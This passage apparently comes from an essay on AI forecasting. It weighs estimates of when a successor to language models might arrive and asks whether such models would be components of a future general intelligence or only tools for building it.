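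Readers had good objections. In 2018, the same rule would have given a 25% chance of a replacement for the transformer within four months. The rule is for guessing when we know only how long something has lasted, and we know more than that about AI. Alexander's own list of landmarks also leads to different estimates. Deep learning came seven years before the transformer, but 43 years after the previous landmark, in 1967. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate, an average gap of seven years implies a 25% chance of a new one within two years, while an average gap of 43 years implies the same chance within about 12. Each of these estimates also rests on a single gap. The calculation shows that a new method could come soon, but very little about how likely that is.

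His second argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law, is that AI companies have no reason to risk a new method while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would use the enormous computing power they have built to try the alternatives that researchers already have, and progress would continue from about where language models had left off.

Alexander and Byrnes both think that a new method could arrive within years. Their main disagreement is about whether it would continue the existing trend. Alexander expects it to, because it would need the same data centres and the same companies. If Byrnes is right that it needs very little computing power, a small group could find it without warning, and graphs of language models' progress wouldn't help predict when. The companies are already looking for new methods while the trend continues. OpenAI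 recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, and Hassabis gives a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

### A part of the machine or a tool for building it

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini compares the usual criticism of language models to a warning about trying to reach the moon by building taller and taller towers. Each tower gets closer, but none will get there. The comparison leaves out the possibility that language models could help design a different kind of system that does reach general intelligence.

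Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that scaling might not give language models the ability to learn continually, but that a scaled-up model might invent a way to do it, "because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty going beyond the methods that produced them. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis thinks it might be enough for models to become good at original research in mathematics and deep learning, even if that skill didn't carry over to anything else, because such research could lead to methods that generalise better.

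A language model could be a component of a future general intelligence, as a lift is part of a tower block, or only a tool for building it, like a crane. To find out which, one could switch the model off once the new system is running. If the system can no longer understand requests or make plans, the model was a component. If nothing changes, it was a tool, even if it did most of the work of building the system. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* draws a similar distinction, asking first whether language models can become AGI, and then whether they could automate AI research even if they can't.

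Some cases fall in between. Engineers might use a language model to write practice tasks for a robot, or to judge its attempts. They could then switch the model off, but the robot's weights would still reflect what the model had taught it. R1-Zero's answer-checking program played a similar role. Engineers might also start training the new system from a language model's weights and change them until little of the original behaviour was left.

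LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes could all be right about the method for building a general intelligence, and language models could still do most of the work of implementing it. For example, Silver's company might one day use training software written by coding agents to build a general intelligence that has never seen human text. The claim that every general intelligence will contain a language model would then be false, even if the company couldn't have built this one without language models.
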